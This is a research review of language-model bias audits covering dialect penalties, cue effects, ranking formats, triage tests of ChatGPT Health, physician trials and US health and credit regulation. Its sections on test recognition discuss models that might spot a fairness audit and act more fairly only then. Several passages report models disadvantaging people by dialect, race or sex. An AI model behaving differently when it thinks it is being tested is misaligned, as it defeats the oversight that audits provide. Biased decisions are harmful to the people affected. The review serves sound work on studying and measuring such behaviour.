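*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters how a prompt signals race or sex. The researchers used everyday questions about health, salaries and the law, such as whether to see a doctor after two days of unexplained weight loss. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex. They signalled that the user was Black or White in four ways: a first name in the chatbot's memory, a note there ("User is a Black male"), past conversations by real users, or the same question rewritten in African American English. They gave the resulting 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

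Researchers measured how far each racial cue moved the answers from those given to the same question without a cue. The Black and White versions of a cue had almost the same effect (correlation 0.98), while different cues for the same race had less similar effects (correlation 0.66). The change in answers therefore depended more on the type of cue than on the race it signalled.

The gap between Black and White users also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues produced gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The count for sex was also eight of nine. A single cue produced a gap in the opposite direction from most cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for sex.

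The majority result could still be wrong. Names rarely gave a different result, but dialect and past conversations often did, and these two are closer than names to how real users reveal who they are. Names and past conversations also tended to produce gaps close to zero, so some of the disagreement is about whether a very small gap is positive or negative.

Different cues produce different results partly because some signal race much more clearly than others. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit note, 9% to 36% of the time from a name, 10% from dialect and less than 2% from past conversations. Cues also change other things about the prompt. For example, rewriting a question in African American English lowered its reading level, and adding a past conversation raised it.

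OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced gaps of 4% to 8% in its answers, larger than those in the other models' answers. It may have reacted only to the phrasing, which would be closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment. Either way, people who write like that would get different answers.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports a similar problem with six cues and suggests that very explicit labels may exaggerate how much models adapt to real users.

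### The penalty for dialect

The best-known evidence on dialect is now dated. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". In a hypothetical trial where such a text was the only evidence, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the defendant used African American English and 62.1% when the defendant used standard English. In a second experiment, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

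These figures measure the models' associations and don't predict verdicts, since no court would convict someone because of a tweet. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, it gave only positive descriptions, so a test with explicit labels would have missed the prejudice. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors didn't produce the same pattern, which suggests that the models weren't just reacting to non-standard writing.

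No repeat of the trial experiments on current models appears to have been published. The closest retest, Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 judged people hireable less often when they introduced themselves in African American English than when they wrote the same thing in standard English, by an average of 30.5 percentage points. But when Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography, all 19 favoured Black names, by an average of 3.1 points. An auditor who tested only names would have concluded that the models slightly favour Black applicants.

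The two experiments used different texts, so the cue may not explain the whole contrast. There were only 15 introductions. Their dialect versions included spellings such as "gon'", so part of the penalty may be for informal writing.

Writing style doesn't matter this much in every task. In Priest's audit of customer complaints, style made almost no difference between groups on average, and the models reacted 49 to 387 times as strongly to changes in relevant facts as to changes in style. But none of his styles signalled race. Style may also matter less when the question is about what happened rather than what the writer is like.

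Stating the group openly doesn't have a consistent effect. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), two small models refused requests more often when users said they were Black, but almost never refused requests in African American English. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap in ratings between dialects grew when a model was given both versions together, and naming the dialects often widened it further, which is the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues' results would suggest.

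### One at a time or side by side

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether the question format could explain why earlier audits disagree. Lukk wrote 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, using names to signal race and sex. Fourteen models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among them.

The models rated Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White claimants and gave Hispanic and Asian claimants smaller advantages. When the same models ranked claimants instead of rating them, the advantage for Black claimants disappeared and Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places below White claimants.

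All these differences are small. When dividing the money, the models gave people $469 more if their need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than if it came from their own choices. The average racial gap was at most $121.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) then looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They put names signalling race and sex on 12 invented cases in each field. Five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each case, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four cases together. The four cases in a ranking differed in quality to disguise its purpose. Across all the rankings, each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position.

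The models answered 40,726 requests, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, they rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half the advantage that Lukk found. The shares of Black and White applicants they shortlisted differed by 0.2 percentage points.

### How small a bias could the study have missed?

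Vohra and Ravikiran checked their analysis by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings and seeing whether it recovered them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50, about half a place, as 0.48, a gap of 0.25 as 0.19, and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but it couldn't reliably distinguish the smallest gap from zero. The gaps in dispute are smaller still, so this check can't show whether they exist. It also tests only the statistics, not whether the models noticed the names.

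Equivalence tests provide better evidence. The researchers used gaps from Lukk's study as the margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. The hiring ratings passed narrowly, because the data ruled out a gap of more than 0.084 points. The lending and triage ratings also ruled out a gap as large as Lukk's.

The first 750 hiring rankings were too few to estimate the gap precisely, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.20 places. After seeing this result, the researchers added 3,000 more rankings, and the combined data ruled out a gap of more than 0.052 places. Adding data after seeing the first result makes the test slightly less convincing, but the researchers had fixed the margin before collecting the new data.

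The study did not extend the lending and triage rankings, so a penalty there remains possible. Even if the measured gap had been zero, its 90% confidence interval would have reached about 0.08 places in lending and 0.14 in triage, beyond the margin of 0.067. The smallest gaps the study would probably have detected were 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage. It could easily have missed a penalty as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants.

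Vohra and Ravikiran also gave the five models Lukk's original charity requests. Both of his effects reappeared in the same direction, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The reversal may therefore depend on the charity requests. It may also depend on the ranking instructions, since Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and say that the original audits forced a strict order.

### Do models recognise a bias test?

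A model that recognises a bias test might treat people more equally than it does in ordinary use. Lukk's results are consistent with this. When requests differed only in the claimants' names, the typical model divided the money equally every time. When he disguised the comparison by giving the claimants different stories, the typical model divided the money equally in only 2% of the race comparisons, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Part of that increase may be noise, because he averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, and different stories allow more random variation.

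Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models directly. In a new session, they showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. One version of the question offered five possible purposes, including a test of fairness, and the other let the model answer in its own words. The results depended heavily on the version:

| Cases the model had ranked | Called a fairness test when given options | Called a fairness test in its own words | Ranked as ties |
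|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical except for names of different races** | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| **Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood** | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| **Different quality, names of different races** | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| **Different quality, names of the same race and sex** | 74% | 5% | 0% |

When given a list of options, the models called 70% of the disguised audits fairness tests, but the list probably suggested the answer. Given the same options, they also called 74% of the rankings in the last row fairness tests, although those rankings didn't compare groups. In their own words, the models called only 2% of the disguised audits fairness tests. That figure may be too low, because the researchers searched the answers for keywords and could have missed some. The researchers treat 2% and 70% as the lower and upper limits on how often the models recognize a disguised audit.

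Because both questions came after the model had answered, they show how the model describes a request when asked, but not whether recognising a test changed its decision.

### Why a tie reveals nothing

The models tied every set of identical cases, which was the correct answer and one the prompt allowed. A fair model would do this, but so would a biased model that recognised the test and adjusted its answers to pass. An auditor therefore can't use the ties to tell the two apart.

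Lukk argues that equal treatment was specific to race and sex, because his models rarely divided the money equally between requests that differed only in the cause of the need. But the cause may be a legitimate reason to give someone more. A hobby is a better comparison because it shouldn't matter, and Vohra and Ravikiran's models also tied cases that differed only in a hobby. The models were just as likely to call those cases a fairness test. Otherwise identical cases and a recognisable test always occurred together, so Vohra and Ravikiran's study can't show which of them led to the ties.

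Forbidding ties would only show how a model chooses between equals, and that choice may depend on the order of the list. Real applicants are almost never identical. Disguised rankings avoid both problems because the cases differ, and the auditor can estimate the effect of race across many rankings.

### Is published bias partly an artefact?

There is a good case that it does, because ordinary flaws in a test can create gaps as large as many published ones. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the case listed first gained 0.11 places (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18). An auditor who always listed the White applicant first could measure a gap of about that size in a model that ignored names. The estimated position effect was about twice the largest demographic effect, though the data can't establish that it was really larger.

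The researchers also made a mistake when testing reworded instructions. One version seemed to make the models rate Black applicants 0.32 points lower, but the names in that part of the study were unevenly distributed, with Black names on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording was only −0.01 points. Other audits have come close to similar errors. In the pain audit, for example, a single name, Greg Baker, created an apparent bias. Run-to-run noise can also look like bias when an auditor counts only changed answers.

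This argument works best for small gaps that change direction from one study to the next. It doesn't easily explain a 30-point dialect penalty in the same direction across 19 models from nine organisations.

### Are null results just tests that models recognise?

The design of an audit could decide its result if models answer differently when they recognize a test. Many audits show a model cases that are identical except for the names, and models nearly always identify this as a fairness test when they see the cases together. Developers also train models to treat people equally, and the standard tests are public. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found that six older open models used "they" more and "he" less when a prompt mentioned gender or looked more like a test. Small changes to prompts from earlier studies often changed or even reversed the measured bias.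 But mentioning gender also changes what the prompt is about, so recognition isn't the only possible explanation.

More realistic prompts can also reveal gaps that simple ones miss. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to screen job applicants without bias. The models showed little bias with simple prompts, but when the researchers added details such as the company's culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12%. A stricter standard may put more candidates near the borderline, where a small preference can change the decision. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates, so the bias that a simple test misses may not be the kind people expect.

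Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring result is the best evidence against test recognition as a general explanation. The models rarely described the disguised rankings as fairness tests in their own words, yet any gap between Black and White applicants was at most 0.052 places. When the models saw one application at a time, none described the request as a fairness test, and the ratings still showed no penalty for Black applicants.

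These results could mean that the models are fair or that the cues were too weak to affect them. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.2 identified Black users from their first names in at most 36% of cases. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't check whether their models registered the names. A name that a model doesn't register can't cause bias, but a real file may contain clearer signals, such as the applicant's own writing.

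### What can one audit establish?

An audit with one cue and one format can show that a model's answers change with that cue in that task. If the auditor has ruled out noise, position and uneven samples as causes, this establishes a problem in that task, even if other tests find nothing. If the audit finds no difference, an equivalence test can rule out a gap above a certain size, but only for the same cue and format. Neither result shows how the model treats a racial group in general.

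A single audit also can't show which of two models is less biased. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) ran ten bias tests on ten recent models, mainly to measure gender stereotypes about jobs. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 1, the model rankings from eight of the tests scored 0.07, while random rankings would average 0.12. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions and the models were similar, so the study could have missed weak agreement. But adding six weaker models, which differed much more, didn't make the rankings agree either.

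The researchers also report that all eight tests detected bias. This is weak evidence, because they averaged the absolute size of each model's score, and random variation would keep that average above zero even if the models were unbiased. The direction of the scores is more informative. Models mostly favoured women when choosing between equally qualified candidates, but followed traditional stereotypes when writing freely. In a similar test of social class, the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions. An employer who uses a model both to choose candidates and to write about them would therefore need to test each task separately.

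## Do test results hold for systems in use?

For most systems, nobody knows yet whether test results hold in use. A typical audit gives a model on its own a short case and one question. In use, a model may read a long record, search for documents, hold a conversation or work through several steps, and a professional may overrule its answer. Researchers have shown that several of these differences change models' answers, but they have rarely measured whether they also change the gap between groups.

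### Which audited tasks exist in practice?

The clearest figure on adoption concerns consumer health advice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and within weeks reported that about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). For hospitals, lenders and courts, most of the evidence consists of single examples, and counts are much harder to find. The table compares the main audited tasks with the closest known uses:

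| Task in the audits | Closest known use |
|---|---|
| Deciding how urgently a patient needs care | Consumer chatbots give this advice, and Duke Cancer Institute has a voice agent on its nurse triage line |
| Choosing a treatment, such as an opioid | Staff at one European hospital mainly want summaries, look-ups and draft notes from their assistant |
| Approving a mortgage or setting its interest rate | Banks use AI (not necessarily language models) to score business borrowers and draft loan memos, and a mortgage assistant checks applicants' documents |
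| Sentencing a defendant or deciding a case | Researchers have tested a tool that helps courts check default judgments |
| Advising someone without a lawyer | Chatbots give such advice on request, and more people now file US federal cases without a lawyer |

The audits of triage and legal advice come closest to real use, because people already ask chatbots such questions. The audits of mortgage approvals and prison sentences are much further from real use, because models in lending and law mostly prepare material for a person to use.

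### What changes outside the test?

A patient's race may be one of a dozen facts in a short test case but one of thousands in a full medical record. That could weaken its effect, but the full record also contains many more clues to who the patient is. It also looks less like a test, which could change how a model responds. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both kinds of text. It used 1,001 real notes on patients admitted to intensive care in Boston, along with a short version of each that gave only the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and vital signs. It changed one of these details at a time and had eight models predict whether the patient would die and how long the stay would last. The models differed greatly in how they reacted to these changes, and the differences were not visible in ordinary accuracy scores.

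Realistic material may make a model more sensitive to irrelevant details, as it did in the GPT-OSS models' triage of children and in the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks. The realistic versions were longer but also differed in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of length.

**Retrieved documents.** Many systems first search a collection of documents, such as treatment guidelines or past judgments, and add what they find to the prompt. The search often turns the request into a list of numbers and picks the documents with the most similar numbers. A word like "Black" changes those numbers, so it can change which documents the model reads. In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which tested small models, changing a demographic detail altered the search results in 28.5% of tests, and race accounted for nearly half of the failures.

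A search can return different documents for two groups without serving either group worse. *Who Benefits from RAG?* (Dehghan and McDonald, 2026) compared accuracy and found that adding a search widened the accuracy gaps between queries associated with different groups. The models it tested wrote articles and titles, and no similar comparison seems to exist for medicine, lending or law, where an AI legal assistant, for example, might find different precedents for two clients before it drafts anything.

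A single question can miss differences that appear later in a conversation. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) tested voice models on decisions where every model had first answered "no" to every speaker. The researchers then pushed back for four more turns. How readily Qwen2.5 reversed its decision depended mainly on the speaker's age, while for GLM-4-Voice it depended mainly on the speaker's gender. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), where each new question depended on the conversation so far, stereotypes sometimes appeared late, or disappeared and came back.

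Neither test was specific to medicine, lending or law. The closest evidence for law comes from Kearney and colleagues, who found slight differences between groups in the answers people got after a real conversation. Conversation could also reduce bias, because a model's follow-up questions can bring out a missing fact that it would otherwise infer from the person's group. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

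No audit in these sectors appears to compare the bias of a whole multi-step system with the bias of its separate steps. The two could differ because small gaps can add up. Suppose an application has to pass four checks, and at each one a model passes 95% of one group and 93% of another. An audit of a single check would find a gap of 2 percentage points. After all four, 81.5% of the first group and 74.8% of the second remain, a gap of about 7 points. This assumes that every check favours the same group and that none corrects an earlier mistake. A later check could also narrow the gap, for example if a blood test shows that a patient is sicker than the model first judged.

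### The same model, different doses

The same model can give different advice when someone else runs it. In their pain audit, Young and Matthews used two copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B, one on their own computer and one through a commercial service. Both had the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but the local copy stored each in about 4 bits and the online copy in 16, so the local copy's weights were rounded much more coarsely.

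When the prompt stated race and sex, the local copy recommended the high opioid dose for White men in 6% of responses, and the online copy did so in 31%. Across all patients, the difference was 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14 to 37), and it was 23 points when the prompt used names instead of stating race and sex. The two copies gave nearly identical pain ratings and offered an opioid about equally often, so an auditor who looked only at those answers would have missed the difference in dose.

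The rounding may have caused this, but the two copies also ran on different software at different providers. Their prompt templates differed too, so the software put different markers around each request before the model processed it. Because all of these differed at once, it's impossible to tell from the data which one mattered, or whether several did. A test of the rounding alone would run both copies on the same machine with the same software and template.

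The audit's result on race and sex largely carried over to the second copy, but its result on how strong a dose patients would get did not. No difference between patient groups changed significantly from one copy to the other, and 26 of the 28 group differences in high-dose recommendations were equivalent to zero within 10 percentage points. One model on two set-ups is too little evidence to show that this pattern is usual.

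### A test of ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health gives its advice directly to the public, with no clinician to check it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested the product itself through its website on January 9–11, days after the launch. According to the study's log, the model behind it was a version of GPT-5 mini.

They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with test results and vital signs and one with only symptoms and history. In each of these 60 vignettes they varied four details:

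- whether the patient was Black or White
- whether the patient was a man or a woman
- whether someone close to the patient had played down the symptoms
- whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport

Two options for each of four details give 16 combinations, so there were 960 responses, each from a new conversation. The product had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Half of the vignettes had a single correct level, and the table shows the results for those:

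| Correct advice | Vignettes | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 51.6% error rate for emergencies attracted the most attention, but it comes from only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the product gave the right advice all 128 times.

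To look for bias, the researchers used the 14 vignettes in which the patient needed a doctor within 48 hours. The advice was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients, a difference of three responses out of 112. The rates were also 17.0% for women and 14.3% for men. For patients who faced a barrier to care, the rate was 14.3%, compared with 17.0% for those who didn't. None of these differences was significant.

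These results are weak evidence of equal treatment. The odds ratio for race was 1.96 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 7.53), so the data are compatible with either a large disadvantage or an advantage for Black patients.

The choice of cases also left little room for a racial gap, because in 13 of those 14 vignettes the answers were almost always right or almost always wrong. In the two asthma vignettes, the advice was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses, whoever the patient was. One other vignette accounted for five of the 35 errors, and the remaining 11 had only two errors in total.

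In the 30 vignettes with two acceptable levels, only playing down the symptoms had a significant effect, even though a detail is more likely to change the answer in borderline cases like these.

Another weakness of the comparison by race is that the prompts described Black patients as Black but didn't mention the race of White patients, so the test compared a stated race with no stated race. Because the researchers ran each combination only once, they also could not measure an instability floor.

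The prompts were also unlike ordinary conversation. They demanded a single letter, even if the product would normally have asked a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this mattered. They gave the four emergency vignettes to six other models and varied the format:

| Patient's message | Answer | Not urgent enough |
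|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter, with explanation | 16.7% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter | 20.8% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |

In every free-text error, the model advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The models often added that the patient should go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. In a real conversation, the patient could check and report the result. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of free-text answers depended on such missing information.

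Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that format can triple a measured error rate, but they used only the versions of the vignettes with a White man, so their comparison can't show whether format would also change a gap between groups. They tested models directly rather than ChatGPT Health, and neither team had data on how people use the product.

### Doctors with a model's advice

When a model advises a doctor, the patient's care depends on what the doctor does with the advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US doctors a video of a patient with chest pain. Half the doctors, chosen at random, saw a White man and the other half saw a Black woman, with both actors following the same script. The doctors didn't know that the patient varied.

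Each doctor answered four multiple-choice questions about risk, triage and treatment. After each answer, the doctor got help from GPT-4 and could change the answer. For the first two questions everyone saw the same prepared advice, and for the last two the doctors could ask the model whatever they liked.

| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
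| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points in both groups, and the researchers conclude that the advice helped without introducing or worsening bias. But doctors who saw the Black woman were 16 points more accurate than the other group before the advice and still 15 points more accurate after it. An earlier study with the same videos had not found this pattern, and Goh and colleagues suggest that their doctors may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching.

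The trial was also small, with 25 doctors in each group and a single case, so it could have missed a moderate difference in how much the advice helped. Because race and sex changed together, their effects could have cancelled each other out.

A more basic limit is that the advice was fair. The prepared answers were identical for both patients, and GPT-4's suggestions stayed similar when the researchers varied the patient's stated race and sex. The trial therefore tested whether doctors would use fair advice unequally. It can't show whether they would notice and reject biased advice, which human reviewers are supposed to do.

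### How a person can correct, pass on or add bias

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women all need urgent care, and a model recommends it for 80 of the men and 76 of the women. What happens to the gap of 4 points depends on the doctor:

| What the doctor does | Men who get urgent care | Women who get urgent care | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| Also catches half of the patients the model missed | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
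| Misses the same patients as the model, and accepts its urgent recommendations for 95% of men but only 90% of women | 76% | 68.4% | 7.6 points |

The doctor in the last row would create a gap even with a fair model. If the model recommended urgent care for 80 patients of each sex, 76% of the men and 72% of the women would get it.

There is some reason to expect doctors to correct a model. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and five models from 2024 and 2025 decide whether patients could stay at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The researchers then swapped or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the text in a more colourful or uncertain tone. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10 points on cases rewritten in the more colourful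 tone.

The researchers also did an analysis limited to cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over the four kinds of rewrite, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, and rose by 0.8 for the physicians. The physicians' accuracy was stable partly because the researchers selected cases in which their majority decision didn't change. The physicians also worked without the models, so the researchers could not observe whether they would overrule a model whose answer had changed with the patient's tone or gender.

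A reader who sees only a model's summary of a case is less able to correct the model. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues gave 36 medical students cases in three formats: an ordinary vignette, a simulated conversation between an AI doctor and an AI patient, and an AI summary of that conversation. The students recommended fewer tests and more self-care after reading the conversations and summaries than after reading the vignettes. The four older models in the study showed no such shift. This part of the study didn't vary the patient's sex or race, so it shows that AI-written text can influence a reader, but not that it disadvantages one group.

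A model's explanation could also influence a reader, even if its recommendation is fair. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model given a patient's background may add assumptions about the patient's lifestyle or whether they take prescribed medicine. A doctor who reads these assumptions may ask different questions or describe the patient differently in the record.

There appears to be no trial like the one by Goh and colleagues for loan officers, lawyers or judges. The doctors' results are a poor substitute, because the chest pain questions had correct answers that a doctor could check against medical guidelines. A loan officer advised to deny a loan can't look up whether the applicant would have repaid it.

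## Do the rules of each sector require such testing?

The rules mostly don't require such testing. As of December 2026, none of the main US, EU or British rules for health care, credit and legal work requires an organisation to run a counterfactual bias audit of a language model and reach a set score. US rules ban some kinds of discrimination and mostly leave each organisation to decide how to look for it. The federal rules for credit became weaker in 2026. The EU's AI Act goes further, but its duties for credit scoring, emergency triage and judicial assistance don't apply until December 2027.

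A strict ban on discrimination can still lead to very little testing. Each patient or borrower sees only their own answer, so nobody notices a gap of a few percentage points between groups unless someone compares them. It therefore matters whether a rule requires this comparison and specifies how to do it.

### Health: "reasonable efforts"

The main US health rule is 45 CFR 92.210, a federal regulation. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in April 2024 under the Affordable Care Act, and that its duties on decision support tools began on May 1, 2025. eCFR's *Title 45* shows that the part of the code containing the rule was still in place on July 13, 2026.

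According to the *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet*, the 2024 regulations apply to organisations that receive federal financial assistance, health programmes that HHS runs, and the health insurance exchanges. That includes nearly every US hospital, because hospitals take Medicare money. A company that offers a health chatbot directly to the public may not be bound if it receives no federal assistance.

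*§ 92.210*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the use of these tools. Organisations also have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those traits, and must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Even a triage flowchart on paper counts as a tool, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, so a language model that recommends a triage level or a treatment should count too.

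The duty to identify tools suits a formula better than a language model. A formula for kidney function has a fixed list of inputs, and anyone can check whether race is one of them. A language model reads whatever is in the patient record, which nearly always includes age and sex and often race, so almost any model used on these records would seem to be covered. The hard part is then reducing the risk, and the rule sets no method or threshold for that. A hospital could call its efforts reasonable whether it ran a thousand counterfactual pairs or asked the vendor for a letter.

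The list of traits also leaves out many of the details that most changed models' outputs in the medical audits, including homelessness, low income, frequent visits and a doctor's doubting tone. The rule covers these details only if they lead to discrimination based on one of the listed traits.

Several other US health instruments ask for disclosure or good practice instead of a test:

- **Certification of health records.** Since January 2025, companies with federally certified record software have had to tell users how they developed the predictive tools they supply and how they checked them for fairness. A company can satisfy a disclosure duty by disclosing a weak check. In December 2025, HHS proposed dropping this requirement.
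- **FDA guidance.** The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, is about which software counts as a medical device. Software can fall outside the definition if, among other conditions, it advises a professional who can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The guidance isn't binding and sets no bias test.
- **Joint Commission guidance.** In September 2025, the main US hospital accreditor and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that recommends assessing AI tools for risk and bias.
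- **TRIPOD-LLM.** This 2025 checklist covers what researchers should report about a medical study of a language model. It affects them mainly through journals that ask for it, and a study can follow it fully and still be too small to detect bias.

The FDA's condition is harder to meet than it looks because the stated reason for an answer may not be what produced it, as with the authorities that models cited in legal tests. A doctor who reviews the stated basis of a recommendation might therefore find nothing wrong, even if the patient's sex had changed the recommendation.

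### Credit: the effects test disappears

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules, called Regulation B. They cover consumer, business and mortgage credit, from the application to debt collection, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

For decades, Regulation B included an "effects test", which made lenders liable for disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed that test and added a statement that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on July 21.

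The CFPB had already told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate-impact enforcement in August.

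Before July 2026, a lender whose model marked down everyone with a short rental history, and so rejected far more Black applicants, might have had to justify the practice under Regulation B. It no longer has to, unless it intended the disparity. Counterfactual pairs that change only a name or a racial label are still relevant, but even a clear result may not prove the intent the CFPB is looking for.

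The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now focuses on statements that show an intent to discriminate and no longer covers those that merely create a negative impression. A chatbot that answered some customers more coldly than others would be more likely to create such an impression than to state a discriminatory policy.

### The arguments over the change

Supporters of the CFPB's final rule say the old approach went beyond what Congress wrote. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), a legal blog post, welcomes the end of tools that looked for "unintended bias" without demonstrating causation. Failure to demonstrate causation is a fair criticism of simple comparisons between groups of real applicants, but a much weaker criticism of a well-run paired test.

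The CFPB received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the rule, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued on May 27, 2026, in Washington. They argue that Congress did intend ECOA to cover disparate impact (Mayer Brown, 2026). Two of the four, BLDS and SolasAI, sell statistical analysis and software for fair-lending compliance. They have a commercial interest in the old rule, but their involvement also suggests that it was one reason lenders paid for such analysis.

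The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, so lenders are already working under the new version. Written arguments run until January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the case will probably reach the Supreme Court. It says the conservative majority there may well side with the CFPB because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims.

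The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent them, says that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms in AI-enhanced products. If she is right, the effects test was removed just as it was becoming more useful, because a model can discriminate through a proxy without anyone at the lender having chosen to.

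Other laws may still cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, a federal law that applies to mortgages. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down in September 2026. The lenders argue that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

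That objection applies to race-conscious remedies, such as Cook and Kazinnik's adjustment for a single racial group. It doesn't apply to testing for a gap, or to remedies such as removing an unnecessary input or changing the prompt for everybody.

### What lenders still have to do

Lenders must still explain a denial, but this duty concerns one applicant at a time and doesn't require them to check whether their models give people from different neighbourhoods different reasons for the same denial.

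Regulation B also still protects the results of certain voluntary self-tests from regulators and from people who sue, provided the lender corrects any likely violations. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending matched pairs of pretend customers to a branch, but not analyses of existing loan files. A counterfactual audit of a language model also creates new information, so a lender could argue that it qualifies. Without this protection, a lender would have a reason not to test, because continuing to use a model after finding a racial gap could look like intent to discriminate. However, protected results usually stay private, which may be one reason the published audits come from universities and not from lenders.

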